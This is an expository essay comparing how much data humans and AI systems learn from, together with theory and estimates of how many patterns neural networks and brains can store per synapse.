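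Text leaves out what a child is looking at when someone speaks, so researchers have put small cameras on children's heads and trained networks on the recordings. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 2024 experiment in which Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child. The network learned to associate some words with the objects they refer to, with no built-in list of objects and no labels apart from the recorded speech. Sixty-one hours is only about five days of a small child's waking life, so some word meanings must be learnable from very little experience.

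Lin and colleagues used a much larger collection, with 863 hours from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months, and got a far worse result. They trained two common types of image-and-text model on it and, for comparison, on roughly equal amounts of other material. They then tested whether each model could choose which of two options matched a word, a description or a short sentence, using vocabulary from that model's own training data.

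| Training material | Model that matches images with text | Model that writes captions |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with written captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%, and publicly available models trained on web-scale data scored between 79% and 93%. The researchers attribute the poor results to how rarely people talk about what is in view. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may say "We're going to Grandma's later" while the child looks at a spoon. To test this, they shuffled the captions among the photographs. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three quarters of the captions were with the wrong photograph, and to chance when all of them were.

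The shuffling shows that mismatched captions harm learning, but mismatches may not be the only reason the model trained on the children's recordings did worse. A model with only a quarter of its captions matched to the right pictures still did much better. Either far fewer than a quarter of the remarks in the recordings match the picture, or something else about the recordings also makes learning harder, such as blurred images or short remarks, which average five words.

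The two head-camera experiments may have had different outcomes because they used different tests. Lin and colleagues included rare words and grammar in theirs, and note that questions remain about how general the earlier result was. Their comparison with children also favours the children, because a two-year-old has been awake for nearly 9,000 hours, about ten times the length of the recordings, and has spent that time with the same few people and objects, while the models learned from fragments of 31 different lives.

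Children also differ in how much language they hear and in which words and sentence types it contains, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), which studies models trained on recordings from the same project. The paper suggests that with so little data, words and constructions missing from the training set may matter more than they do for large models. The formulas that predict how large models improve with more data may therefore be inaccurate at this scale.

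### Chicks and networks raised on the same scenes

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick has seen. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compares vision transformers with chicks from an earlier experiment by Wood. The chicks hatched in the dark, and each then lived alone in a chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the screens showed this object from new angles next to an unfamiliar object. Chicks tend to stay near the first object they see, and these chicks spent more time near the familiar object, even when the new angle changed its appearance a great deal.

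Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a virtual camera through it, collecting 80,000 images for each of the four conditions in which the chicks had grown up. They used these images, without labels, to train vision transformers, which are the same general type of network as language models but process images. One network learned by giving similar representations to images that followed each other within 0.3 seconds, since these usually show the same thing. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart using the network's representations. The larger versions of the network did as well as the chicks or better.

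The amount of visual experience was also similar. If a visual system learns from ten images a second and a newborn is awake half the time, it gets about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in a week. The network went through its 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million. Gwern cites this experiment as one of several narrow comparisons in which networks seem about as sample-efficient as people or animals.

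In the test, however, the network had help that the chicks did not, because its classifier learned from 11,000 labelled images, including some of the unfamiliar object. Pandey and colleagues also tried a version without any labels, which did better than chance, but they don't report that it matched the chicks. The task is narrow too, since it only requires telling two objects apart.

The experiment also qualifies Gwern's point about redundancy, because the networks improved steadily as the number of images rose from 1,250 to 10,000 to 80,000, even though every image showed the same nearly empty chamber. A learner that sees slightly different views of one object can learn what stays the same when the object turns. Repetitive visual data therefore has some value, though far less than its size in bits suggests.

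### Driving and StarCraft

The most striking ratios come from comparing a person's practice at one skill with everything a machine learned from. In Patel's example, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software switched on. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those distances represent about 6.7 million hours of driving for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

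StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time. A person can become competitive in well under a year of play. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the game's top rank in 2019, first imitated 971,000 human games of about ten minutes each, or 18 years of play. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. DeepMind didn't report the total game time for this self-play, but 12 learning programs ran for 44 days, each taking in about 25,000 new steps of play a second. At 0.37 seconds of game time per step, that is an estimated 13,300 years.

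Both comparisons in the table include the person's earlier waking life, counted as 16 hours a day for 16 years before the first driving lesson and 20 years before the first game of StarCraft. The StarCraft comparison also allows for a full year of continuous play by the person.

| Skill and system | Machine's hours | Ratio to practice alone | Ratio to practice and earlier life |
|---|---|---|---|
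| Driving, Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 70 |
| Driving, Tesla | 330 million | 17 million | 3,600 |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | 117 million | 13,000 | 930 |

The ratios for driving could be too high or too low. They count all the miles the cars have driven, but the companies may not have trained on all of them. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and including those would raise its corrected ratio to several hundred or more. The ratios also compare different levels of skill, since 20 hours of practice produces a beginner, while a driverless car has to be safe from its first day on the road.

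A self-driving system also has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance, so some of those miles make up for the network's small size, though how many is uncertain. Patel calculates from a scaling law for language models that even unlimited size would cut the data these models need only about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would lower Tesla's ratio to 360. But his calculation starts from a model whose size and data are well balanced, and a network limited by a car's memory might gain more from extra size.

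For AlphaStar, the ratio depends mostly on whether games against itself count as data. The human games alone amount to 18 years, not much more than the 14 years of waking life and practice in the table. AlphaStar had to play the games against itself in the real software, so excluding them would leave out most of what it needed. The argument for excluding them is that they require only computing time, and human players also go over games in their heads without those hours being counted. AlphaStar is also seven years old, so its ratio may be a poor guide to current methods.

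### Which choice matters most

Counting only words, current models have had between 50,000 and about a million times as much data as an adult. Adding about 100 billion tokens to the adult's total for sensory input lowers the ratio to between 100 and a few thousand, and the corrected figures for driving and StarCraft fall in roughly the same range. The claim that people have had more data depends on counting raw bits, which is hard to defend given the evidence from blind people.

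The ratio therefore depends far more on how one counts sensory input than on any other choice. Adding sensory input as compressed tokens divides the ratio by about 500, and using raw bits instead of tokens divides it by another 10,000 or more. Choosing a person aged 18 rather than five changes the ratio only fourfold, and choosing a different estimate of a leading model's training text changes it perhaps tenfold or twentyfold.

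## How many patterns can a network store for each connection?

A network can store more patterns than it has connections only if it stores very little information about each one. This matters for comparing brains with artificial networks, because a brain that stored more patterns than it has synapses might seem to use some principle that artificial networks lack. In the standard models, a single neuron can learn yes-or-no labels for about twice as many patterns as it has synapses, while a network that must reproduce whole patterns needs hundreds or thousands of synapses for each one. Some newer models store far more patterns than they have neurons, but they need many more connections or somewhere else to store the information.

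### The information bound

Suppose a network has S synapses and each can be in 2^b distinguishable states, so that it holds b bits. The whole network can then be in at most 2^(Sb) states. To store P independent patterns of I bits each, it needs a different state for each of the 2^(PI) possible collections of patterns. Therefore

P × I ≤ S × b, or P/S ≤ b/I

A network can store more patterns than it has synapses only if each pattern takes fewer bits than one synapse can store. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) cites an estimate that biological synapses have at most 26 distinguishable strengths, which would be 4.7 bits per synapse. A million such synapses could store at most 4.7 million yes-or-no labels, or 4,700 black-and-white images with 1,000 independent pixels each.

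This calculation works only if the patterns are independent. Chou (1987) points out that any associative memory, a network that returns a whole pattern when given part of it, can store an unlimited number of patterns if they are all identical. He therefore defines capacity as the number of patterns a memory can store for most possible collections. When patterns resemble each other, as faces do, the network needs to store only the information in each one that the others don't already supply.

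The b in the formula also has to include everything about a synapse that learning can change. If learning can alter a synapse's internal chemistry or choose which two cells the synapse connects, b may be larger than the number of distinguishable strengths suggests.

### One neuron and its synapses

The simplest model of a neuron has one weight per synapse and responds if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. It can learn to sort patterns into two groups, such as odd and even handwritten digits. Theorists measure its capacity by training it on random patterns with random labels, so that there is no rule to learn.

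Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling P patterns a neuron with d weights can learn. As long as the patterns have no accidental alignments, the number is

L = 2 × Σ (P − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1

With three weights and four patterns, the neuron can learn 14 of the 16 possible labellings. With six patterns it can learn 32 of 64, and with twelve only 134 of 4,096. The share is exactly half whenever there are two patterns per weight. In neurons with many weights, the share falls steeply around this point. A neuron with 1,000 weights has about a 99% chance of learning random labels for 1,900 patterns, but only a 1.5% chance for 2,100.

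In the 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit of two patterns per weight with a method that also works for patterns that resemble each other. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* notes that mathematicians have since proved her formula for weights that can take any value. The limit depends only on how many inputs the neuron uses. A neuron that uses any 500 of its 1,000 inputs can typically sort up to 1,000 random patterns, according to the result in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (2025).

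Here patterns do outnumber synapses, by two to one. This doesn't violate the information bound, because each label is one bit and Gardner's weights have unlimited precision. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, calculated that the limit falls to about 0.83 patterns per synapse when each synapse has only two possible strengths. That is just below the one label per synapse that the information bound allows. Their method wasn't rigorous, but Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*, proved that the true value is at most 0.847.

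A neuron that has learned these labels can't reproduce any of the patterns, and it may not have learned anything useful about new ones. Cover calculated how often a new pattern is left undecided, meaning that some weights that fit the learned labels would label it "yes" and others "no". He assumed that the labels follow some rule that the neuron can represent. By his formula, nearly every new pattern is undecided for a large neuron that has learned fewer than two labels per weight, so a neuron can store 1,900 labels perfectly and have no basis for the next one. The share of undecided patterns falls to half at three labels per weight and to a tenth at eleven. Cover didn't account for real patterns tending to cluster by category, which makes generalising easier.

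### Reproducing whole patterns

In a Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, every neuron connects to every other. In each pattern, a neuron is either active (+1) or silent (−1). To store a pattern ξ in a network of N neurons, the learning rule changes the weight between neurons i and j by

Δw = ξᵢξⱼ / N

This strengthens the connection between two neurons in the same state and weakens it between two in different states.

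A network of four neurons that has stored the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) can recover it from the cue (+1, +1, −1, +1), in which the last neuron is wrong. The weights from the other three neurons to the last one are −¼, −¼ and +¼. Multiplying each weight by the state of the neuron it comes from and adding the results gives −¾, so the last neuron switches to −1. The totals for the other three neurons have the correct sign, so those neurons stay as they are.

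Each additional pattern a network stores adds interference. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, gives the limit for random patterns as 0.138 per neuron, if up to about 1.5% of each recovered pattern may be wrong. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore hold 138 patterns, but it has about a million synapses, which is more than 7,000 for each pattern. Since each pattern contains 1,000 bits, the network stores about 0.14 bits per synapse.

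This learning rule can be much worse at storing patterns that resemble each other. If the same neurons are active more often than chance across all the patterns, the network may store only a fixed number of them, no matter how many neurons it has.

Other learning rules store more, up to two patterns per neuron with the best possible weights. This matches the limit for a single neuron because each neuron in the network must also give the right yes-or-no answer for every stored pattern. The million synapses then hold 2,000 patterns of 1,000 bits, or two bits per synapse.

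To reach this limit, the network has to go through the patterns repeatedly and correct its errors, whereas Hopfield's rule stores a pattern after one exposure. As the network gets closer to the limit, it also needs a more complete cue to recover the rest of a pattern.

### Sparse patterns

A network can hold more patterns if only a few neurons are active in each, because the patterns then overlap less. In the simplest such model, which Willshaw and colleagues proposed in 1969, each synapse starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the two neurons it connects are active in the same pattern. The network stores the most information when half of its synapses have switched to 1. In a very large network, each synapse then holds up to 0.69 bits. Palm (1980) calculated in *On associative memory* that a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 one-bit elements can hold more than 688,000 bits.

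Tsodyks and Feigelman adapted Hopfield's rule to sparse patterns in 1988. According to Fusi, the number of patterns such networks can store can grow almost as the square of the number of neurons, and so almost in proportion to the number of synapses. But this requires the share of active neurons to shrink as the network grows, so that each pattern activates only a handful of cells and contains little information. Fusi considers this plausible for a small local circuit, but not for a much larger one.

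Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, studied sparse patterns with neurons that can fire at different rates. They found that when a small share a of the neurons is active, the number of patterns grows roughly in proportion to

C / (a ln(1/a))

where C is the number of synapses that each neuron receives from others in the network. Reducing the active share from 10% to 1% would therefore increase the number of patterns about fivefold. The information per synapse hardly changes, because each pattern contains less.

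Region CA3 of the rat hippocampus, a structure important for memory, has about 600,000 neurons on the two sides of the brain, each with about 12,000 synapses from other neurons in the region. Treves and Rolls assume three memories for each synapse on a single neuron, which gives 36,000 memories for the whole region. The region has about 7.2 billion such synapses, or 200,000 for each memory, so "three memories per synapse" is easy to misread as meaning that memories outnumber synapses.

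### When new memories overwrite old ones

Hopfield's rule assumes that a synapse can keep growing stronger or weaker without limit. In the early 1990s, a team led by Daniel Amit tried to build an associative memory on an electronic chip, where synapses had a limited range of strengths. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing. Fusi and Abbott showed in 2007 that nearly any synapse with such a limit has this problem.

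Suppose a synapse has two strengths, and each new memory resets it with probability q. Resetting erases whatever the synapse held before. After t further memories, the share of synapses that still carry a given memory is proportional to

q(1 − q)^t

The memory's strength relative to the noise from all the others is this share times the square root of the number of independent synapses. As a rough illustration, suppose a network has a million synapses and can retrieve a memory as long as its relative strength is at least 1. If q is one half, a new memory starts at a strength of 500 but is lost after about nine more memories are stored. If q is 1%, it starts at only 10 but lasts for about 230 more. No choice of q makes it last for more than about 370. So synapses that learn quickly from one experience also forget quickly. Giving each synapse m levels of strength multiplies the number of memories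 by at most m².

A more complicated synapse can largely avoid this trade-off. In Benna and Fusi's 2016 model, each synapse has a chain of internal variables, each slower to change than the one before. The fastest is the synapse's strength, and the others might be concentrations of molecules. Neighbouring variables move towards a common level, like water in connected tanks. A new memory changes the strength at once and then spreads gradually to the slower variables, which protect it. The number of memories can again grow in proportion to the number of independent synapses, and each synapse needs only a few more variables as the network grows. These variables hold the extra information, so the model stores more by raising b.

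In *Memory capacity of networks with stochastic binary synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel calculated how much a network can store when it is shown each pattern only once. In their model, each synapse is either on or off. It may switch on when both of its neurons are active, and off when only one is. In a very large network that is shown each pattern once, a synapse holds up to 0.083 bits. If the network is shown the patterns many times and learns slowly, a synapse holds up to 0.69 bits, about eight times as much.

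The table compares the number of patterns stored with the numbers of neurons and synapses in several of these models. In the rows for sparse networks, 10 to 15 of the 10,000 neurons are active in each pattern.

| Model | Patterns | Bits per pattern | Patterns per neuron | Patterns per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron with 1,000 synapses of unlimited precision | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
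| Hopfield network, 1,000 neurons | 138 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.00014 |
| The same network with the best possible weights | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Sparse network, 10,000 neurons, each pattern seen once | 7,800 | about 160 | 0.8 | 0.00008 |
| Sparse network, 10,000 neurons, each pattern seen many times | 70,000 | about 110 | 7 | 0.0007 |

The figure of 2,000 patterns per neuron in the top row includes only the neuron that gives the answer. Including the 1,000 neurons that supply its inputs lowers the figure to about two.

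The last row applies only if each pattern is exactly the same every time it is shown to the network. A network can store fewer patterns when it learns each category from varied examples, such as one letter in different people's handwriting. The limit falls from 70,000 to 20,900 when each example shares only about 90% of its active neurons with the pattern to be learned, and to 8,900 at 80%.

Formulas for very large networks can also overestimate capacity. Dubreuil and colleagues found that networks of 10,000 to a million neurons that see each pattern once reach only 20% to 40% of the predicted capacity.

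### Judging whether something is familiar

Recognising a face as familiar takes much less information than picturing it. Tyulmankov explains that a network with N² synapses can recall about N patterns of N bits each, or recognise about N² patterns, which takes roughly one bit each. One learning rule for recognition weakens the connections between neurons that are active together, so familiar patterns produce a weaker response than new ones.

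The number of bits needed depends on how many errors can be tolerated. Suppose a memory accepts every item it has seen, but wrongly accepts 10% of new ones.

1. In any one state, the network accepts about a tenth of all possible items.
2. The chance that a random list of P items falls entirely within this tenth is (1/10)^P.
3. To handle nearly every possible list, the network therefore needs at least about 10^P different states.
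4. Distinguishing that many states takes P × log₂ 10 bits, or 3.3 bits per item.

A memory that recognises every old item needs at least 3.3 bits per item if it mistakes 10% of new items for old ones, and 6.6 bits if it mistakes 1%. If it may also miss 10% of the old items, the minimum with 10% false alarms falls to about 2.5 bits. At 3.3 bits per item, a network could in principle recognise at most 0.3 items per synapse if each synapse stores one bit, and 1.4 if each stores 4.7 bits. Familiar items could therefore outnumber synapses, but only slightly, and only if the network used nearly all of its storage to recognise them.

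The number of items a person can recall is a poor guide to how many the brain has stored. Fusi describes a model by Tsodyks and colleagues in which each recalled word leads to the most similar word in memory, until the sequence starts to repeat. In the model, a person with p words in memory recalls about √(3πp/2) of them, or 22 out of 100 and 69 out of 1,000. The other words are still in memory, but the search doesn't reach them.

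### Where dense associative memories keep their patterns

In 2016, Krotov and Hopfield described dense associative memories, which can store far more patterns than a Hopfield network with the same number of neurons. They do this by giving the stored pattern closest to the cue much more influence than the others.

Suppose a cue has a similarity of 0.6 to the right pattern and 0.2 to each of ten others. A Hopfield network in effect squares these similarities, so the right pattern contributes 0.36 and the others contribute a total of 0.40, enough to cause interference. If the network instead raises the similarities to the fourth power, the right pattern contributes 0.13 and the others a total of only 0.016.

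With higher powers, the number of patterns can grow as N², N³ or faster, where N is the number of neurons that represent the pattern. With an exponential function, it can grow as 2^(N/2), which is about 10^15 patterns for 100 neurons. Fusi's rough figure for the number of synapses in the human brain is also 10^15.

Building such a memory from ordinary connections between pairs of neurons takes extra storage, which the exponential formula leaves out because it counts only the visible neurons. The simplest design adds a hidden neuron for each stored pattern. The weights of its connections to the 100 visible neurons store the pattern. The hidden neuron responds according to how similar the cue is to its pattern, then pushes the visible neurons towards that pattern. To store 10^15 patterns, the network needs 10^15 hidden neurons and 10^17 connections, so it holds about one pattern per neuron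 and 0.01 patterns per connection.

A network can do without hidden neurons if its connections join more than two neurons at a time. But if each connection joins three neurons, the network needs a separate weight for every possible trio, about N³/6 in total, while the number of patterns it can store grows as N². The number of patterns per weight still shrinks as the network grows.

Chou showed in 1987 that the capacity of an associative memory can grow exponentially with the length of the patterns used as cues. If a memory has to tolerate errors in 10% of a cue's N bits, the limit is about 2^(0.53N) patterns. A design by Pentti Kanerva can reach this rate of growth, but it keeps its data in separate storage locations, whose number has to grow with the number of patterns.

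Transformers already use a version of this idea. Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that one kind of dense associative memory retrieves patterns by the same calculation as attention in a transformer. The stored patterns correspond to the tokens in the prompt, and each token adds to the working memory the model needs.

It is less clear how a brain could do this. Tyulmankov notes that nobody knows a biologically plausible learning rule that achieves such capacities, and that researchers usually train these networks by gradient descent.

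### Astrocytes and dendrites

A brain might also keep memories outside its synapses. Kozachkov and colleagues suggested in 2025 that they could be stored with the help of astrocytes, brain cells that wrap fine branches called processes around synapses. In their model, calcium moves between an astrocyte's processes, so activity at one synapse can influence a synapse between two other neurons. This gives the network interactions among four neurons at a time, as in a dense associative memory.

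In the idealised version of the model, N neurons have about N² synapses, but the number of patterns they can store grows as N³, so a large enough network would store more patterns than it has synapses. However, the model stores the patterns in the strengths of the links between pairs of processes, and there are about N⁴ of these links. A network of 1,000 neurons would have about a million synapses and about a trillion links, counting both directions.

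The proposal is theoretical, and the network's capacity depends on how many of these links an astrocyte can adjust separately. An astrocyte can touch around 100,000 synapses, which would make about five billion pairs of processes. If calcium moves mainly between neighbouring processes, the astrocyte has far fewer links to adjust and the network can store much less.

Hawkins and Ahmad argued in 2016 that a single neuron can recognise hundreds of patterns because of its dendrites, the branches that receive most of its synapses. The standard model of a neuron adds all its inputs into one total. In a real neuron, roughly 8 to 20 active synapses close together on one dendrite can trigger a local electrical spike, so each small group of synapses can detect its own pattern.

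A neuron with 5,000 synapses in groups of 20 could detect 250 patterns this way. That is one pattern for every 20 synapses, far below Cover's limit of two labels per synapse, but the detection is reliable. Suppose 1% of the surrounding cells are active at any time, and ten active synapses out of 20 are enough to trigger a group. The group then responds even if half of its pattern is missing, while the chance that a random pattern triggers it is about two in 10^15. The neuron can also learn a new pattern on an unused stretch of dendrite without disturbing the old ones.

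Much of the information in this scheme lies in which cells connect to the dendrite. Specifying one cell out of 200,000 takes almost 18 bits, while 26 distinguishable strengths can hold only 4.7 bits. If learning can freely choose the connections, a synapse may store more information than its strength alone can hold. But a dendrite can usually connect only to cells whose fibres pass close by.

### Recognising combinations that were never stored

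A network can recognise far more patterns than it has stored if they are combinations of familiar parts. Suppose drawings of faces vary in 15 features, such as the nose and hair, and each feature has ten versions. A network that has stored these 150 parts can correctly describe any of the 10^15 possible faces, even one it has never seen. It needs no extra storage for each face, because the picture itself shows which parts are combined.

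Knowing the parts makes the description of each face shorter, but the network still has to store something about every face it is supposed to remember. A complete description of one face takes 15 × log₂ 10, or about 50 bits, so storing a million of them separately takes about 50 million bits. Recognising the same million faces as familiar, with 10% false alarms, still takes at least 3.3 million bits.

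The Omniglot program of Lake and colleagues used the same principle when it broke a new character down into familiar pen movements. Reading works this way too, since someone who knows 26 letters can read out any of the roughly 140 trillion possible ten-letter strings. Counting everything a person can identify therefore overstates how many patterns their brain has stored. To measure storage, an experimenter has to ask for something that people can't work out from the parts, such as the name that goes with a face or whether the face appeared in last week's session.

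## Does the brain hold more patterns than it has synapses?

The brain almost certainly stores fewer patterns than it has synapses. Someone who learned one new pattern every waking second for 70 years would still have about 68,000 synapses per pattern. People can recognise far more patterns than they have synapses, including sentences they have never heard, but artificial networks can also recognise far more patterns than they have parameters.

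### The argument

The argument that brains must work differently from current AI goes like this:

1. People can recognise a vast number of patterns.
2. This number is larger than the number of synapses in the brain.
3. The brain therefore can't store patterns the way a deep network, a neural network with many layers, stores them in its parameters.
4. So current AI methods are missing something basic.

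The neuroscientist Danko Nikolić comes close to this argument in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015). He assumes that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and that each can take about 24 strengths (4.6 bits). He multiplies 100 trillion by 24 to get 2.4 × 10^15 "states", which he considers the largest number of inputs to which an adult could respond differently without learning anything new. His example of such an adult is the patient known as H.M., who could form no new long-term memories after brain surgery but could still read and hold a conversation.

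Nikolić then counts the five-word sentences that an educated English speaker could form in the order adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun. He assumes a vocabulary of 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs and 3,000 adjectives, which gives about 2 × 10^18 sentences. That is several hundred times the number of states, so by this reasoning most pairs of sentences should sound the same, but they don't.

Nikolić does a similar calculation for vision. If a person can recognise 10,000 kinds of object and take in four at a time, there are 10^16 possible scenes, before counting differences in each object's shape, size and colour. He concludes that no new algorithm or architecture could bring a conventional network of reasonable size to human-level intelligence. He proposes adding mechanisms that quickly rearrange the network to suit each input.

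Krotov and Hopfield raise a narrower problem in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020). A circuit whose neurons connect only in pairs may be unable to store enough unrelated memories. This limit is a reason to look beyond the original Hopfield network, but it doesn't apply to deep networks in general.

### How many synapses, and how precise?

The research group AI Impacts estimates in *Information storage in the brain* that a human brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. Many writers use 100 trillion, a round figure that makes the argument slightly easier to defend.

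The best-known estimate of how much one synapse can store comes from 2015 work by Thomas Bartol and colleagues, described in the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*. The team reconstructed tissue from a rat's hippocampus and found that a single nerve fibre sometimes made two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses had received the same signals, so a difference in their sizes would show how imprecisely the brain sets them, and they differed by only about 8%. The largest synapses in the tissue were 60 times the size of the smallest. From these two figures, the team calculated that there could be about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. Researchers had previously assumed one or two bits.

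Mohammad Samavat, Bartol and others later analysed such pairs with a method that takes more account of noise. They found 24 categories of strength, with each synapse holding between 4.1 and 4.6 bits, according to the Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024). Both results come from rats, and synapses in other parts of the human brain may be more or less precise.

At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could hold about 59 terabytes. AI Impacts gives a range of 10 to 100 terabytes but calls the assumptions behind such figures simplistic. Some synapses may store nothing or duplicate others, and the brain may also store information outside its synapses. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate 50 terabytes but consider this a vast overestimate, because most combinations of synaptic strengths would not produce a working brain.

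### How much do people remember?

People can remember thousands of pictures after seeing each of them once. In 1973, the psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures for five seconds each, over several days. He then tested them with pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and they picked the old one 83% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't remember, they remembered about 66% of the pictures, or 6,600.

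Remembering that a picture is familiar may require little detail, so Timothy Brady and colleagues made the test harder in 2008. They showed 14 people 2,500 objects for three seconds each, then asked which of two pictures they had seen. People chose correctly 92% of the time when the other picture showed a completely different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different position or condition.

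At the rate in Standing's experiment, a person who did nothing else while awake for 70 years would remember about 190 million pictures. Even if they learned one new pattern every second, 16 hours a day, and forgot nothing, they would have about 1.5 billion patterns. Each pattern could then have 68,000 synapses, which at 4.7 bits per synapse could store 40 kilobytes, about the size of a small compressed photograph. To have more patterns than synapses, the person would need to learn more than 68,000 patterns a second.

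Real networks of neurons probably can't use their synapses so efficiently. Dubreuil and colleagues found that model networks shown each pattern only once store at most about 0.02 to 0.03 bits per synapse. Even at 0.02 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could hold more than 1,000 bits for each of the 1.5 billion patterns, far more than the few bits needed to recognise one as familiar.

Another estimate comes from recordings of individual neurons in people's brains. Some of these neurons respond to pictures of one person and to almost nothing else. They are often called grandmother cells, after the idea that a person might have a cell for recognising their grandmother. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin calculate from such recordings that these cells could represent 100,000 categories or more. The estimate depends heavily on how many silent cells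 the electrodes missed, but it would have to be a billion times larger to match the number of synapses.

In 1986, Thomas Landauer used memory experiments with words, pictures and other material to estimate how many bits of information people retain. His estimate was roughly two bits a second, or about a billion bits over a lifetime, which is only 125 megabytes.

Zheng and Meister estimate how fast people can take in information by counting how many alternatives a person distinguishes in a given time. For example, a good typist presses ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. In 2018, the world record for memorising the order of a pack of cards was 12.74 seconds. There are about 2^226 possible orders, so the rate was 18 bits a second. A person taking in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years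 would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. The human genome could contribute at most another 0.8 gigabytes.

| Quantity | Estimate | Synapses for each, out of 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures remembered in Standing's experiment | 6,600 | 15 billion |
| Categories represented by grandmother cells, Collins and Jin | 100,000 or more | up to 1 billion |
| One pattern per waking second for 70 years | 1.5 billion | 68,000 |
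| Bits retained over a lifetime, Landauer | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Bits taken in over 100 years, Zheng and Meister | 30 billion | 3,300 |

The 10-bit figure covers only what people can show they have taken in. Their eyes deliver millions of bits a second, and some of this might change synapses without their noticing. Zheng and Meister accept that nobody can rule this out, because any test has to rely on equally slow behaviour, but they doubt that it adds much. For example, kittens raised among vertical stripes develop a different visual cortex, but learning that nearly all lines are close to vertical takes only about three bits. That is one simple statistic, and learning what thousands of kinds of objects look like could take far more. Even a thousand times the 30 billion bits, though, would fill less than a tenth of the 50 terabytes.

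### Recognising more patterns than one stores

Nikolić's total for the brain is so low because he adds the states of different synapses when he should multiply them. Two synapses that can each take 24 strengths have 24 × 24 = 576 joint states, not 48. For 100 trillion synapses, the number of joint states has more than 100 trillion digits. Nikolić does multiply when he combines the brain's ordinary network with the mechanisms he proposes to add, which is why his proposal seems to solve the problem.

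Collins and Jin distinguish a brain's storage state, which is its pattern of connections and their strengths, from its activity state, which is the pattern of neurons firing at a given moment. The storage state limits how many unrelated things a person can remember. The number of sentences or other inputs a person can tell apart depends on the activity state, so the number of joint states doesn't limit it either. Even 100 neurons that can each be on or off can represent about 10^30 different inputs.

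A tiny network can therefore respond differently to each of Nikolić's sentences. Numbering the sentences in binary takes 61 digits per sentence. A network with 61 input neurons, one for each digit, can connect each input to an output neuron that copies it, and so respond differently to every sentence using 61 synapses. This network doesn't understand the sentences. Understanding them requires knowing roughly 14,000 words and how their order affects the meaning, but it doesn't require a separate entry for each sentence.

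Language models already do what Nikolić's calculation rules out. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, less than a five-hundredth of the number of connections in his imagined network, and can repeat or discuss any of these sentences. There are about ten million sentences for every parameter. Attention in such models may be a version of the rapid rearrangement that Nikolić proposed, but the counting argument doesn't show that a network needs such a mechanism, since the 61-synapse network doesn't have one.

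Simple image classifiers also recognise more inputs than they have parameters. Suppose a network with 100,000 parameters correctly classifies a picture of a handwritten 3 by a wide margin. Leaving each of 50 background pixels unchanged or brightening it slightly gives 2^50, or about 10^15, possible pictures. The network will classify nearly all of them as a 3, although it has stored none of them.

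### More synapses than experiences

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods used to train neural networks, describes the opposite imbalance in an online question session reposted as *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016). The brain has 10^14 synapses and a life lasts roughly 10^9 seconds, so he concludes that people have many more parameters than data. Determining the strengths of all those synapses would take about 100,000 separate pieces of information per second. Only the senses could supply that much, so Hinton infers that people must do most of their learning without being told the right answers.

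He makes a similar calculation in the AIhub interview *What is AI?* (2022). People move their eyes to a new point at most about 10 billion times in a lifetime, which leaves at least 10,000 synapses for each look. Statisticians traditionally advised against using a model with more parameters than data because it might overfit, so from their point of view it is surprising that people generalise at all.

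Hinton tested this with a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. He trained a network with about half a billion parameters, to give it roughly the brain's ratio of connections to examples, and it still learned to recognise digits. Networks this large can memorise random labels, but they find real structure when the data has it. Hinton's explanation is that the network soon makes no errors on the training images, and training hardly changes it after that. Real regularities are presumably also easier to fit than many coincidences, though he says researchers don't fully understand why.

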